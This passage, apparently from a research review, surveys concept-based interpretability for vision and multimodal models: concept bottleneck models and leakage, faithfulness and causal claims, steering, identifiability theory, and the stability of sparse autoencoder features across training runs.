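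Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), a partly different team, responded with a compromise in *Concepts Worth Having*. They observed that CLIP's score for a named concept may be wrong even though its embeddings place similar images close together. In their model, VH-CBM, a person labels the concepts for a few images, and a Gaussian process predicts the labels for the rest. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts the value at a new point mainly from nearby labelled points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The researchers used this uncertainty to choose which concepts the person should label next.

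They used 340 labelled images per dataset and added a fourth dataset, Derma, which contains photographs of skin lesions. The table shows F1 scores for the concepts. "Machine labels" gives the best score among LaBo, the label-free CBM and VLG-CBM.

| Dataset | Share of images labelled | Machine labels | Ordinary CBM, same share | VH-CBM with CLIP | VH-CBM with DINO | Ordinary CBM, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
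| Shapes3D | 0.7% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Derma | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

A few hundred labelled images thus recover much of what machine labels lose, with the largest gains where the machine labels were worst. These gains are not due only to the Gaussian process, since a plain linear classifier trained on DINO embeddings with the same amount of labelling did about as well on CelebA and Derma. Disentanglement on CelebA stayed at 0.40–0.43, far below the 0.75 that full expert labels gave.

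On CUB, VH-CBM with DINO identified species with an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.69 for the CBM with all expert labels. A better image encoder may explain the difference. Leakage may also contribute, because VH-CBM's final layer receives continuous scores, but the study did not measure it.

### One bottleneck for images and text

All these models classify images. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) builds a CBM for inputs that combine an image with a text. In its main example, the model assigns news articles to a newspaper section (sports, music, food or technology) from a photograph and the article's abstract.

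Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed 195 concepts for this task. To label an article with a concept, the researchers added CLIP's similarity between the concept and the photograph to a language model's similarity between the concept and the abstract. Their model, f-CBM, joins CLIP's embeddings of the photograph and the abstract into one vector, and a linear layer turns this vector into a single score per concept for the whole article.

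The model limits leakage in two ways. During training it adds a penalty based on CTL:

penalty = ([I(score; label) − I(annotated concept; label)] / H(label))²

The usual way to estimate mutual information is to sort values into bins, but training requires an estimate that changes smoothly with the scores. Moreau and colleagues therefore estimate it by placing a small bell curve around each data point. The penalty starts at zero and grows during training so that the model can learn the concepts first.

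The second measure is a more flexible final layer, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which replaces each weight with a learned curve and adds up the curves' values. With a single weight, doubling a score has to double its effect. If the true effect levels off, training may distort the scores to compensate. A curve can level off too, so this distortion isn't needed, and a user can still plot the curve. The curve linking "championships" to the sports section, for example, rises and then flattens.

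Moreau and colleagues compared f-CBM with a CBM whose two parts they trained separately, a multimodal version of the label-free CBM, and CT-CBM, which keeps only concepts that it can detect reliably. These are the results with the smaller of two CLIP models:

| Model | Accuracy, news | CTL, news | Accuracy, birds | CTL, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without a bottleneck | 98.5% | – | 91.3% | – |
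| Separately trained CBM | 97.3% | 0.027 | 66.2% | 0.032 |
| Label-free | 98.1% | 0.388 | 69.8% | 0.063 |
| CT-CBM | 98.3% | 0.377 | 70.2% | 0.029 |
| f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.005 | 79.3% | 0.026 |

On news, f-CBM loses less than a percentage point of accuracy and almost eliminates measured leakage. On the harder bird task, which has 15 species from CUB, it is 12 points less accurate than CLIP but still the most accurate of the bottleneck models. With the larger CLIP model, it leaks more on birds than the separately trained CBM (0.045 against 0.025) but is 13 points more accurate. In separate trials on news, the penalty reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075. The curves reduced it from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the error of the concept scores.

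The model trains on a penalty derived from CTL, so a low CTL is expected, and correction tests are more informative. When the researchers replaced predicted concept scores on news data with the annotated values, one concept after another, only f-CBM kept improving. The separately trained CBM improved at first and then declined slightly, the label-free model hardly changed, and CT-CBM got worse, as a leaky model would.

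The main reservation is that the annotated values are similarity scores from other models, and nobody checked them. If CLIP rates "athletic performance" higher for food articles than for music articles for no good reason, CTL counts that difference as part of the concept. The penalty also applies to scores that carry too little information, so it pushes f-CBM to reproduce the difference. The corrections in the test come from the same values, so they show what happens when f-CBM's scores are changed to match the annotations, and a human editor might correct them differently. In the bird task, the researchers also generated the texts from each bird's labelled attributes, so the input already describes many of the concepts.

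Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead use two bottlenecks, one for CLIP's image embeddings and one for its text embeddings. Both are designed to score the same list of concepts. Their model, MM-CBM, compares an image's concept scores with those of each class description, rather than using a final classifier. It multiplies the image's score for each concept by the class description's score for the same concept, adds up the largest products and divides by the lengths of the two score vectors. The model predicts the class whose description gets the highest result, so users can add classes by writing new descriptions.

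After training on ImageNet, MM-CBM reached 81.9% accuracy on that dataset, compared with 83.9% for a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings. It reached only 36.3% on CUB, compared with CLIP's 62.3%, when it used a general list of 15,000 concepts and wasn't trained on CUB. Shi and colleagues suspect that the general list lacks the attributes that distinguish bird species.

They also tested corrections by raising the scores of all concepts labelled as present in an image. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on CUB. When they shuffled which concept each label referred to, accuracy fell to 81.1% and 53.5%, so the benefit depends on raising the right concepts. But the labels come from an object detector that, like VLG-CBM's, searched each training image only for concepts proposed for that image's class. If the researchers labelled the test images the same way,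 the corrections contained information about the correct class, and a user who does not already know the class would probably gain less.

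## Faithfulness, or whether the model uses the concepts

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model's prediction in fact depends on. Suppose a model estimates the weight of a ball from a picture. Its last activation has two coordinates, the ball's redness r and its size s, and its estimate is

y = 3s

The estimate does not depend on redness, so an explanation that mentions redness is unfaithful. It could still do well on four other criteria. It could be plausible, since some readers would believe that a ball looks heavy because it is dark red. Redness is perfectly decodable, because a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) can read it off the first coordinate. Redness and size together reconstruct the activation exactly, and they are complete, meaning that their values are enough to work out the model's output. Someone has to change r and see that y stays the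 same to discover that the model does not use redness.

Plausibility can work against faithfulness. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may find an explanation easier to understand when it confirms what they already believed. Choosing explanations by readers' reactions would then favour the ones they expect, whether or not those reflect what the model does. Agreement with people is still a common standard. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), which breaks video embeddings into concepts, acknowledges that neither its method nor the earlier ones on the same benchmark establish a causal link to the model's behaviour.

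### Decodable but unused

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a real case in a vision transformer that counts shapes. They trained it on images of one to ten black shapes until it counted the shapes correctly in every test image. The model has a vector for each patch and a CLS token, an extra vector that gathers information from the whole image. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the vector for a patch containing a shape.

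Huang and Chang used activation patching to test whether the model used this information. They ran the model on one image, copied an activation, and pasted it into the same place while the model processed another image. Pasting a shape's final-layer activation from an image with two shapes into an image with one did not change the answer. This is partly because vision transformers usually compute the answer from the CLS token alone, so patch activations at the very end cannot affect it. The probe's accuracy does not indicate whether these activations affect the answer.

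The reverse happened in the middle layers. Probes read the count from these patches rather poorly, yet pasting one of them changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though the shape in that patch was the same in both images. A low probe score therefore doesn't prove that a patch is irrelevant.

Larger models show the same mismatch. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined a direction in Qwen3-VL-8B that affects spatial reasoning far more than random directions of the same length do. That direction distinguished navigation problems from Boolean logic problems with only 54.0% accuracy, while single random directions averaged 82.5% and a probe on the whole activation reached 100%.

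*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) studied a robot-control model that turns images and instructions into movements. Single features in the model perfectly distinguished tasks that involved a concept such as "put" from tasks that didn't. But when features chosen for their match with concepts were removed, the robot's success rate on a related set of tasks stayed at 93%. Removing features that track the robot's movements lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points. The concepts may still matter, because other features may carry the same information as the ones removed.

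### What a completeness guarantee proves

Reconstruction and completeness are at least connected to each other, as Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. They split a model into a part h that computes the activation and a part g that turns the activation into an output. As in a sparse autoencoder, an encoder computes concept scores and a decoder uses them to approximate the activation. Their framework has three errors, each a root mean square over the inputs:

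- The reconstruction error RE compares the activation with its approximation.
- The fidelity error FE compares the model's output with the output that g computes from the approximation.
- The model completeness error MCE compares the model's output with the best prediction that any function could make from the concept scores.

The theorem says that

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE

where L is the most by which g can magnify a change in the activation. For the ball, L = 3, so if reconstruction is off by 0.1, the weight estimate is off by at most 0.3. The second inequality follows directly from the definition of L. The first holds because decoding the scores and applying g is one of the functions that MCE allows, and the best function cannot be worse than this one.

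Kůr and colleagues also ask when the concepts' contributions add up to the full prediction. If the decoder and g are both linear apart from constants, three ways of measuring a concept's contribution give the same number: adding the concept to an empty list, removing it from the full one, and multiplying its score by the output's sensitivity to it. Together with the constant term, the contributions then add up to the rebuilt model's output, and the only remaining error is FE.

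In tests on ResNet-50, the fidelity error was about a quarter of its upper bound just before the final layer and a tenth of it one stage earlier. The error was below the bound partly because the reconstruction errors lay mostly in directions that have little effect on the classifier's output. With a nonlinear decoder, the upper bound for contributions was 100 to 1,000 times the actual error, which is too loose to be very useful.

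The guarantees also hold for concepts that a person would reject. We can write the weight estimate in terms of p = r + s and q = r − s:

y = 1.5p − 1.5q

For a ball with r = 3 and s = 1, the contributions are 6 and −3, which add up to 3, as they should. If we repaint the ball so that r = 2, the contributions become 4.5 and −1.5. The explanation changes but the prediction doesn't, and all three errors are zero in both cases. Kůr and colleagues state that their results concern the recovery of outputs, and that the meaning of the concepts needs a separate evaluation.

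### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, or rungs of a ladder. Suppose a classifier labels faces as young or old, and we want to know what role grey hair plays.

1. **Association.** Does the classifier say "old" more often for people with grey hair? A set of labelled photographs is enough to answer this. But grey-haired people also tend to have wrinkles, and the classifier may rely on those.
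2. **Intervention.** If we made everyone's hair grey and left the rest of the picture alone, how often would the classifier say "old"? Pearl writes this as P(old | do(grey hair)), to distinguish it from P(old | grey hair), the share among people who happen to have grey hair.
3. **Counterfactual.** The classifier called this particular woman young. Would it have called her old if her hair had been grey? An average over many faces does not settle what would have happened with hers.

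To answer the third question, we can run the neural network again on the same photograph with one thing changed, but making that change is difficult. The result shows the effect of grey hair only if the edit turns the hair grey and keeps the rest of her face as it was. The same problem arises when researchers edit an activation instead of a picture, and Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual claim therefore needs a model of what stays fixed.

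They mainly complain that interpretability papers often make claims from a higher rung of the causal ladder than their evidence supports. A probe gives evidence of association, but papers report that the model "encodes" or "represents" a concept. Activation patching is an intervention, and it can show that changing a component is sufficient to change the output. It doesn't show that the component is necessary or is the only mechanism, because other routes through the network may have the same effect. Steering, which means adding a concept's vector to the activations, shows that the vector can control the output, but the model itself might never use that vector, and the vector might combine several concepts.

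Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how common this is. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models and compared the rung of each claim's wording with the rung of its method. For 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher rung than the method's (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). The share was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the mismatch.

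The study depends on treating "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, researchers often use the word to mean only "is decodable from". Excluding the cases that rested on such conventional wording lowered the share to 47.0%. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding. Seven language models repeated it with moderate agreement, but they could share biases. People checked the facts for 43 of the claims and corrected 16% of them. The study is good evidence that the field's vocabulary is loose, but, as Joshi and colleagues warn, it does not show that half the findings are wrong.

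### An audit of unstated assumptions

Even evidence from the right rung supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) gives an example from earlier work, in which researchers patched what seemed to be the direction for a known feature and saw the expected change in behaviour. They then got the same change by patching a perpendicular direction, so the first result had not shown that the behaviour depended on the feature's direction. That result relied on the unstated assumption that patching would not open another route to the same behaviour.

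Economists who make causal claims usually have to state the assumptions behind them. To see whether interpretability researchers do the same, one person examined ten papers, chosen by hand to cover four kinds of method. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed them in part. Eight of the ten fully or partly relied on a validation score, such as how much the output changes after an ablation (removing a component), instead of stating their assumptions.

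Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers. Neither coder found a dedicated section in any of them. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a validation score for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.43 on this question and only 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

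Lin and Liu consider the complete absence of dedicated sections their firmest result. But the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has such a section. The ten-paper audit is better evidence because it included a search of the main texts, though it is small and nobody repeated the coding. Lin and Liu recommend that authors say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions it needs, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. This is sensible whatever the exact numbers.

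### Measuring a concept's effect on a prediction

Bjøru and colleagues show what answering the counterfactual question about grey hair involves. Besides the classifier, they need a generator that redraws a photograph with different concepts, and a causal model of how the concepts affect one another. They measure a concept's effect by its probability of sufficiency:

P(ŷ would be "old" if hair were grey | hair is not grey, ŷ is "young")

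Here ŷ is the classifier's prediction, not the person's real age. To estimate the probability, they took the 1,505 test photographs of people without grey hair whom the classifier had labelled young, turned the hair grey, and counted how often the prediction changed. It changed for 31.8% of them, and much more often for men (58.0%) than for women (18.1%), which might prompt a developer to look for bias. Adding glasses changed the prediction for only 0.2%.

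The causal model matters when one concept affects another. For a second classifier, which predicts the dataset's label "attractive", Bjøru and colleagues assumed that makeup can change how the nose and eyebrows look. For young women without makeup whom the classifier had not labelled attractive, adding makeup changed the prediction with probability 0.410 if these effects were included and 0.353 if they were not. The graph and the data alone do not determine the first probability exactly, but every causal model compatible with both gives a value between 0.401 and 0.442.

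The results can differ sharply from those of TCAV, which measures how often a small step in a concept's direction raises the class score. For arched eyebrows, among people the classifier had called unattractive, the two methods gave:

| Change | Answer becomes "attractive" | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Add, women | 3.4% | 0.995 |
| Add, men | 0.3% | 0.977 |
| Remove, women | 8.5% | 0.011 |
| Remove, men | 21.4% | 0.011 |

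The first two rows are compatible, since a small step could raise nearly everyone's score without changing many answers. The last two are harder to reconcile. According to TCAV, removing arched eyebrows should lower the score for almost everyone, yet removing them made the classifier call a fifth of the men attractive. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV's direction also picks up concepts that tend to accompany arched eyebrows.

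The generator could also be at fault. The researchers checked only by eye that it changed the intended concept and nothing else, and they admit that its images of grey hair were of poorer quality, which may have influenced the classifier. A language model helped choose the direction of the arrows in the causal model. The framework defines the right quantity, but the accuracy of its estimates depends on the generator and the causal model. The experiments used ordinary image classifiers, not multimodal models.

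### Steering and removing concepts in vision-language models

For multimodal models, researchers usually edit activations instead of redrawing the picture. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, replaced one colour with another. With v_A as the unit vector for red and v_B for blue, they changed every visual token h to

h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B

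The edit removes however much red a token contains and adds the same amount of blue, so a token with no red is unchanged. Vectors for six colours were learned from computer-drawn shapes and tested on 60 real photographs with three models. After the edit, Qwen2.5-VL described a red rose as blue and otherwise wrote normally.

One way to find the vectors was to train a probe to detect the colour. Another was to average the activations for that colour and subtract the overall average. The second method consistently worked better. A probe learns whatever best separates the training examples, which may not be what the model uses.

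The broadest test comes from Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*. For each concept, they took 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and averaged the difference between the activations. They added this vector at a single layer while the model processed other images, and recorded how often the model's text mentioned the concept, using 5,000 test samples. The table gives the success rate at the best layer for six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

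| Type of concept | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, such as happiness | 75.4% | 55.6–90.0% |
| Object, such as a cat | 58.7% | 39.5–64.7% |
| Visual style, such as cartoon | 25.7% | 11.8–56.2% |
| Abstract concept, such as justice | 25.3% | 16.0–36.0% |

Deng and colleagues infer that models represent emotions more separably than abstract concepts. But the success rate also depends on how easily a word fits into a description. "Happy" suits many scenes, while "cat" contradicts a picture without a cat. They found that such conflicts often kept object names out of the text.

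Subtracting an object's vector made the models mention the object much less often, which Deng and colleagues take as proof that the vector is necessary. Yet the model's internal score for the object's name rose steeply. They suggest that the model compensates by drawing more on the image, which still shows the object. The edit may instead have disrupted text generation, as very strong steering did in their other tests. Subtracting random vectors of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations.

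A model may also use a concept for one output but not another. Deng and colleagues extracted a vector for the auxiliary lines that people draw to solve geometry problems. Adding this vector made words such as "parallel" more likely, but not words such as "connect" or "extend", and accuracy on the problems hardly improved. An explanation that lists "auxiliary line" might therefore be faithful to how the model describes a figure but not to how it solves the problem.

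Removing concepts from a dictionary can be quite precise. In an example from *VisualScratchpad* (2026), a model's caption for an underwater picture covered four topics. Switching off each of four groups of dictionary units removed one topic and left the others. But this example covers only one picture, and *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that most SAE units in vision models either were hard to interpret or had little effect when used for steering.

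Researchers can also use interventions to name units. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave a model an empty image, activated one SAE unit in its image encoder, and asked the model to describe the image. The description shows how the unit affects the model's output, whereas the usual method shows which images activate the unit. Combining the two methods produced the best names.

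### Explanations that models write themselves

It would be simpler to ask a multimodal model for its reasons. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*. The models had to classify images of everyday objects, textures, flowers and pets after seeing one or five labelled examples of each of two to four classes. The five conditions ranged from no explanation to statements in description logic, a formal language for defining categories that software can check.

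| What the model had to write | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | LLaMA 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class label only | 96.9% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 88.5% |
| Short explanation in ordinary language | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 90.3% |
| List of visible features | 96.9% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 88.5% |
| Features and if–then rules | 95.8% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% |
| Description logic | 96.2% | 92.4% | 83.0% | 88.9% |

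Average accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with description logic. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining is harder than predicting alone, but most of the drop comes from Qwen. Without Qwen, the average falls by less than one point, and LLaMA does slightly better with description logic than with no explanation. The results support the narrower conclusion that a demanding explanation format can lower some models' accuracy.

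A separate language model graded the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Description logic scored 2.31 for mentioning the important things in the image, compared with 3.62 to 3.70 for the other formats. Of the nine criteria, naming features that distinguish the chosen class from the others was most consistently linked to correct answers (correlations of 0.21 to 0.35).

None of this measures faithfulness, because the grader could judge only whether the image, the answer and the explanation fitted together. If a model calls a flower a rose because of its colour but writes that it recognised the petals, the explanation could still get full marks. The link with correct answers has a similar limitation, because it is hard to name features that support a wrong class when the image doesn't show them. The models could also give a correct label with a false reason, such as the wrong number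 of petals. Testing faithfulness would mean changing the petals in the image and checking whether the answer changed.

### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers think that such tests matter less than whether a method works. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view from Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025), who propose choosing practical tasks where success would bring researchers closer to their real goal, and judging methods by their performance on those tasks. Some evidence supports this approach. Concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve, and steering vectors can make language models refuse requests, even without proof that the models use those concepts or vectors.

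Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task is informative about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would work on the task but fail elsewhere. They cite probes that failed on new kinds of data, and edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question. With a guarantee, users would at least know which assumption to check before relying on the method and what to expect if it fails.

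How much a guarantee matters depends on the claim. A user who wants to recolour roses in captions can test the method on more roses. But a claim to a regulator that a hiring model ignores gender covers untested cases, and a good benchmark score is not enough to support it. A guarantee helps there only if its assumptions hold for the model in question, and Joshi and colleagues agree that this is the practical difficulty.

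## Identifiability, or whether data determine the concepts

Redness (r) and size (s) fitted the embeddings of the ball pictures exactly, but so did the mixtures p = r + s and q = r − s. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions together leave only one possible value for it.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the formal definition. A statistical model assigns a distribution P_θ of observable data to every value of its parameters θ. It is identifiable if two different values never give the same distribution:

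P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂

A coin with an unknown chance of heads meets this condition, since enough tosses reveal the chance. Suppose instead that a program draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is at least zero. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so no number of results can distinguish μ = 1 and σ = 2 from μ = 3 and σ = 6. Only different data or further assumptions could distinguish them, so a better algorithm would not help.

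### Grades of identifiability

Hidden variables are almost never identifiable in this strict sense. We cannot determine from pictures whether redness is variable 1 or variable 2, or whether it runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Researchers therefore prove that a method recovers the variables "up to" certain changes, such as reordering or rescaling them. The more changes a theorem allows, the less we can learn from it about individual concepts.

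| Grade | What the method may return | Example for the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Up to order and scale | The true variables in any order, each multiplied by a constant | −2s and 5r |
| Up to order and a function of each variable | An invertible function of each true variable | s³ and eʳ |
| Up to blocks | Invertible functions of groups of variables, without mixing between groups | Redness, plus the ball's position as distance and angle |
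| Up to a linear map | Any invertible linear mixture of all the variables | r + s and r − s |

The first two grades recover concepts one at a time. Recovery up to blocks is enough when people think of a block as a single concept, such as position. Marconato and colleagues allow the same kind of mixing in their definition of alignment. Recovery up to a linear map does not answer our original question, because p and q are as good an answer as r and s. It is still useful to someone who has labels for redness, because they can use a linear probe to find redness in the mixture.

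### The same answer and the true answer

Researchers use "identifiability" for two different goals. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, call a method statistically identifiable if every training run gives the same representation, up to simple changes such as a rotation. They call it structurally identifiable if that representation also matches the variables that produced the data. Both definitions allow a small error ε.

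A program that always returned p and q would be consistent, but it would be wrong if redness and size produced the pictures. Researchers can check consistency by training the model twice, which is much easier than checking correctness, because that requires knowing the true variables. Consistency is still necessary, because if two runs return concepts that differ by more than order and scale, at most one run can be right.

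### R² and MCC

Researchers do know the true variables when a program has generated the data. They then commonly report two scores. For R², they fit a regression, usually a linear one, that predicts each true variable z from all the recovered variables together:

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

Here ẑ is the prediction and z̄ is the average of z. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the regression does no better than always guessing the average.

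The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between each recovered variable and the true variable it is paired with. The variables are paired one to one so that the total absolute correlation is as high as possible.

R² and MCC correspond to different grades of identifiability. Suppose that redness (r) and size (s) are independent and equally variable, and that a method returns p = r + s and q = r − s. R² is 1, because r = (p + q)/2 and s = (p − q)/2. MCC is 0.71, because p and q each have an absolute correlation of 1/√2 with both redness and size. This is the lowest MCC that any rotation of two such variables can give, so 0.71 does not mean the method is 71% right. With four variables, equal mixing gives an MCC of 0.5.

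MCC can be misleading in other ways. If redness and size have a correlation of 0.8, a method that returns redness twice gets an MCC of 0.9 without finding size. If the sizes 1 to 5 are equally common, the variable (s − 3)² has a correlation of zero with size, even though it depends only on size.

### Why independence is not enough

One natural way to rule out p and q would be to require that the concepts be statistically independent. This fails if redness and size follow bell curves. Let r and s be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them by any angle θ:

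r′ = r cos θ + s sin θ
s′ = −r sin θ + s cos θ

The joint density of r and s is (1/2π) exp(−(r² + s²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation doesn't change that distance, so r′ and s′ are also independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. If we rotate the two directions in embedding space to match, the new variables predict the same pictures, equally often. After a 45-degree rotation, r′ is p/√2 and s′ is −q/√2.

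Other distributions can remove this ambiguity. If redness and size each vary evenly between −1 and 1, the possible balls fill a square. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the square stands on a corner, and a ball with the highest possible r′ must have s′ = 0, so the rotated variables are no longer independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) therefore searches for linear combinations of the data that are independent of one another. It recovers the true variables up to order and scale if they are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and the data are a linear mixture of them. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the proof to the 1950s.

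ICA can also make networks more consistent across runs. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues prove that if a network's outputs are the same in every run, its activations at an inner layer are nearly the same up to rotation, reflection and shift. ICA can then remove the rotation. The guaranteed error is proportional to √(2L + L²), where the layers above change distances by at most a factor of 1 + L. The square root is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1, so even slight stretching weakens the guarantee, and L is hard to measure. They need a similar limit on how the true variables produce the data to conclude that the resulting axes are also the true variables.

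Photographs are not linear mixtures of redness and size, and independence is of little use once the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function. The mathematician Georges Darmois showed why in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) generalised his construction. Take people's height x₁ and weight x₂, and compute each person's weight percentile among people of the same height:

g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

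Among people of any given height, weight percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so height and percentile are independent. Together they determine weight. But we could equally have started with weight, or with the sum of height and weight, instead of height. Any observed variable could therefore pass for one of the independent causes, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd. Assuming that the causes are non-Gaussian doesn't help, because a further function can give each new variable whatever distribution we like.

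Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent variables z with a density, infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z, yet make every coordinate of f(z) change with every coordinate of z. If f(z) produced the images, a method that found z has found variables that each mix all the true ones, and no number of images can show whether z or f(z) produced them.

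The theorem covers arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem ignores the structure of real images, so a method could still succeed if its built-in preferences suited that structure. To see whether existing methods succeed, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random starting points each. The starting point and the training settings mattered more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true variables.

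Researchers can avoid these results by restricting the mixing function or by using more than a single pool of images. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that rely on time series, or on an extra observed variable such as the country where the data come from. Interventions, which the next section covers, are another source of information.

### When can a method discover a trained model's concepts?

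Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, asked the same question about explanations of trained models. Their motivating example is an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. The concept "darkness" accounted for much of the prediction, and most training pictures of jack-o'-lanterns had dark backgrounds. If the explanation method had mixed darkness with another concept, a user could easily have missed the role of darkness.

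They assume that K true components z produced each image, and that the model's embedding is e = Dz for some invertible matrix D. A discovery method returns a matrix M whose rows are concept directions. It identifies the components if, for every image,

Me = PSz

where P changes only the order and S only the scale. Leemann and colleagues carried over known theorems about PCA and ICA to this setting and added two methods for components that depend on one another.

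| Method | What the components must be like | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Their directions in the embedding are perpendicular |
| ICA | Independent, with at most one Gaussian | – |
| Disjoint mechanisms | Anything | At any moment, each component affects different pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | Anything | The components' effects on the pixels are perpendicular, and their relative strengths vary between images |

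Dependence matters because real concepts often occur together, like darkness and jack-o'-lanterns. The disjoint-mechanisms method looks for directions whose scores respond to separate parts of the image, such as a bird's wings and legs. The independent-mechanisms method needs the extra condition about strengths because the effects alone may not determine a single division into concepts. If "left sky" and "right sky" always affected the image equally strongly, "upper sky" and "lower sky" would fit just as well. Both methods also require an encoder that ignores any change to the image that the components could not have caused.

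Leemann and colleagues tested the methods on Shapes3D after correlating pairs of components, using three pairs and four kinds of autoencoder. Their score, DCI, is highest when each discovered concept predicts exactly one component and each component has exactly one such concept. Compared with the autoencoder's own coordinates, the disjoint-mechanisms method raised the score in 11 of the 12 cases, by 2% to 29% (median 8%), and lowered it by 22% in the other. The largest gain was from 0.497 to 0.641, but ICA reached 0.574 on the same model.

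In a test on a classifier, the scores depended heavily on choosing the right assumption. ICA scored 0.65 and the disjoint-mechanisms method 0.37 when the components were independent, but 0.41 and 0.44 when two of them were strongly correlated. Someone looking for unknown concepts cannot directly check which case applies. Leemann and colleagues also acknowledge that most real images meet the pixel conditions only approximately.

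The method is also limited to finding exactly as many concepts as the embedding has coordinates, because M is a square matrix. This matters for large multimodal models because, with superposition, an embedding would represent more concepts than it has coordinates. Many researchers therefore use SAEs and rely on sparsity instead.

### Sparse autoencoders from one run to the next

Sparsity does not ensure that an SAE learns the same features each time it is trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 units on the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random initialization. The runs shared only 30% of their units. TopK SAEs were less consistent than older ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to break down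 a model's activations, and that researchers should not treat its units as a complete list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 units each on GPT-2. They counted a unit as present in another SAE if that SAE had a vector whose cosine with the unit's vector was at least 0.7. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most units were either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The 75% does not contradict Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

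The units that hardly ever reappeared contributed little to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions. Removing four times as many of them did much less damage than removing the stable units. They also tended to respond to surface features of the text. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable units.

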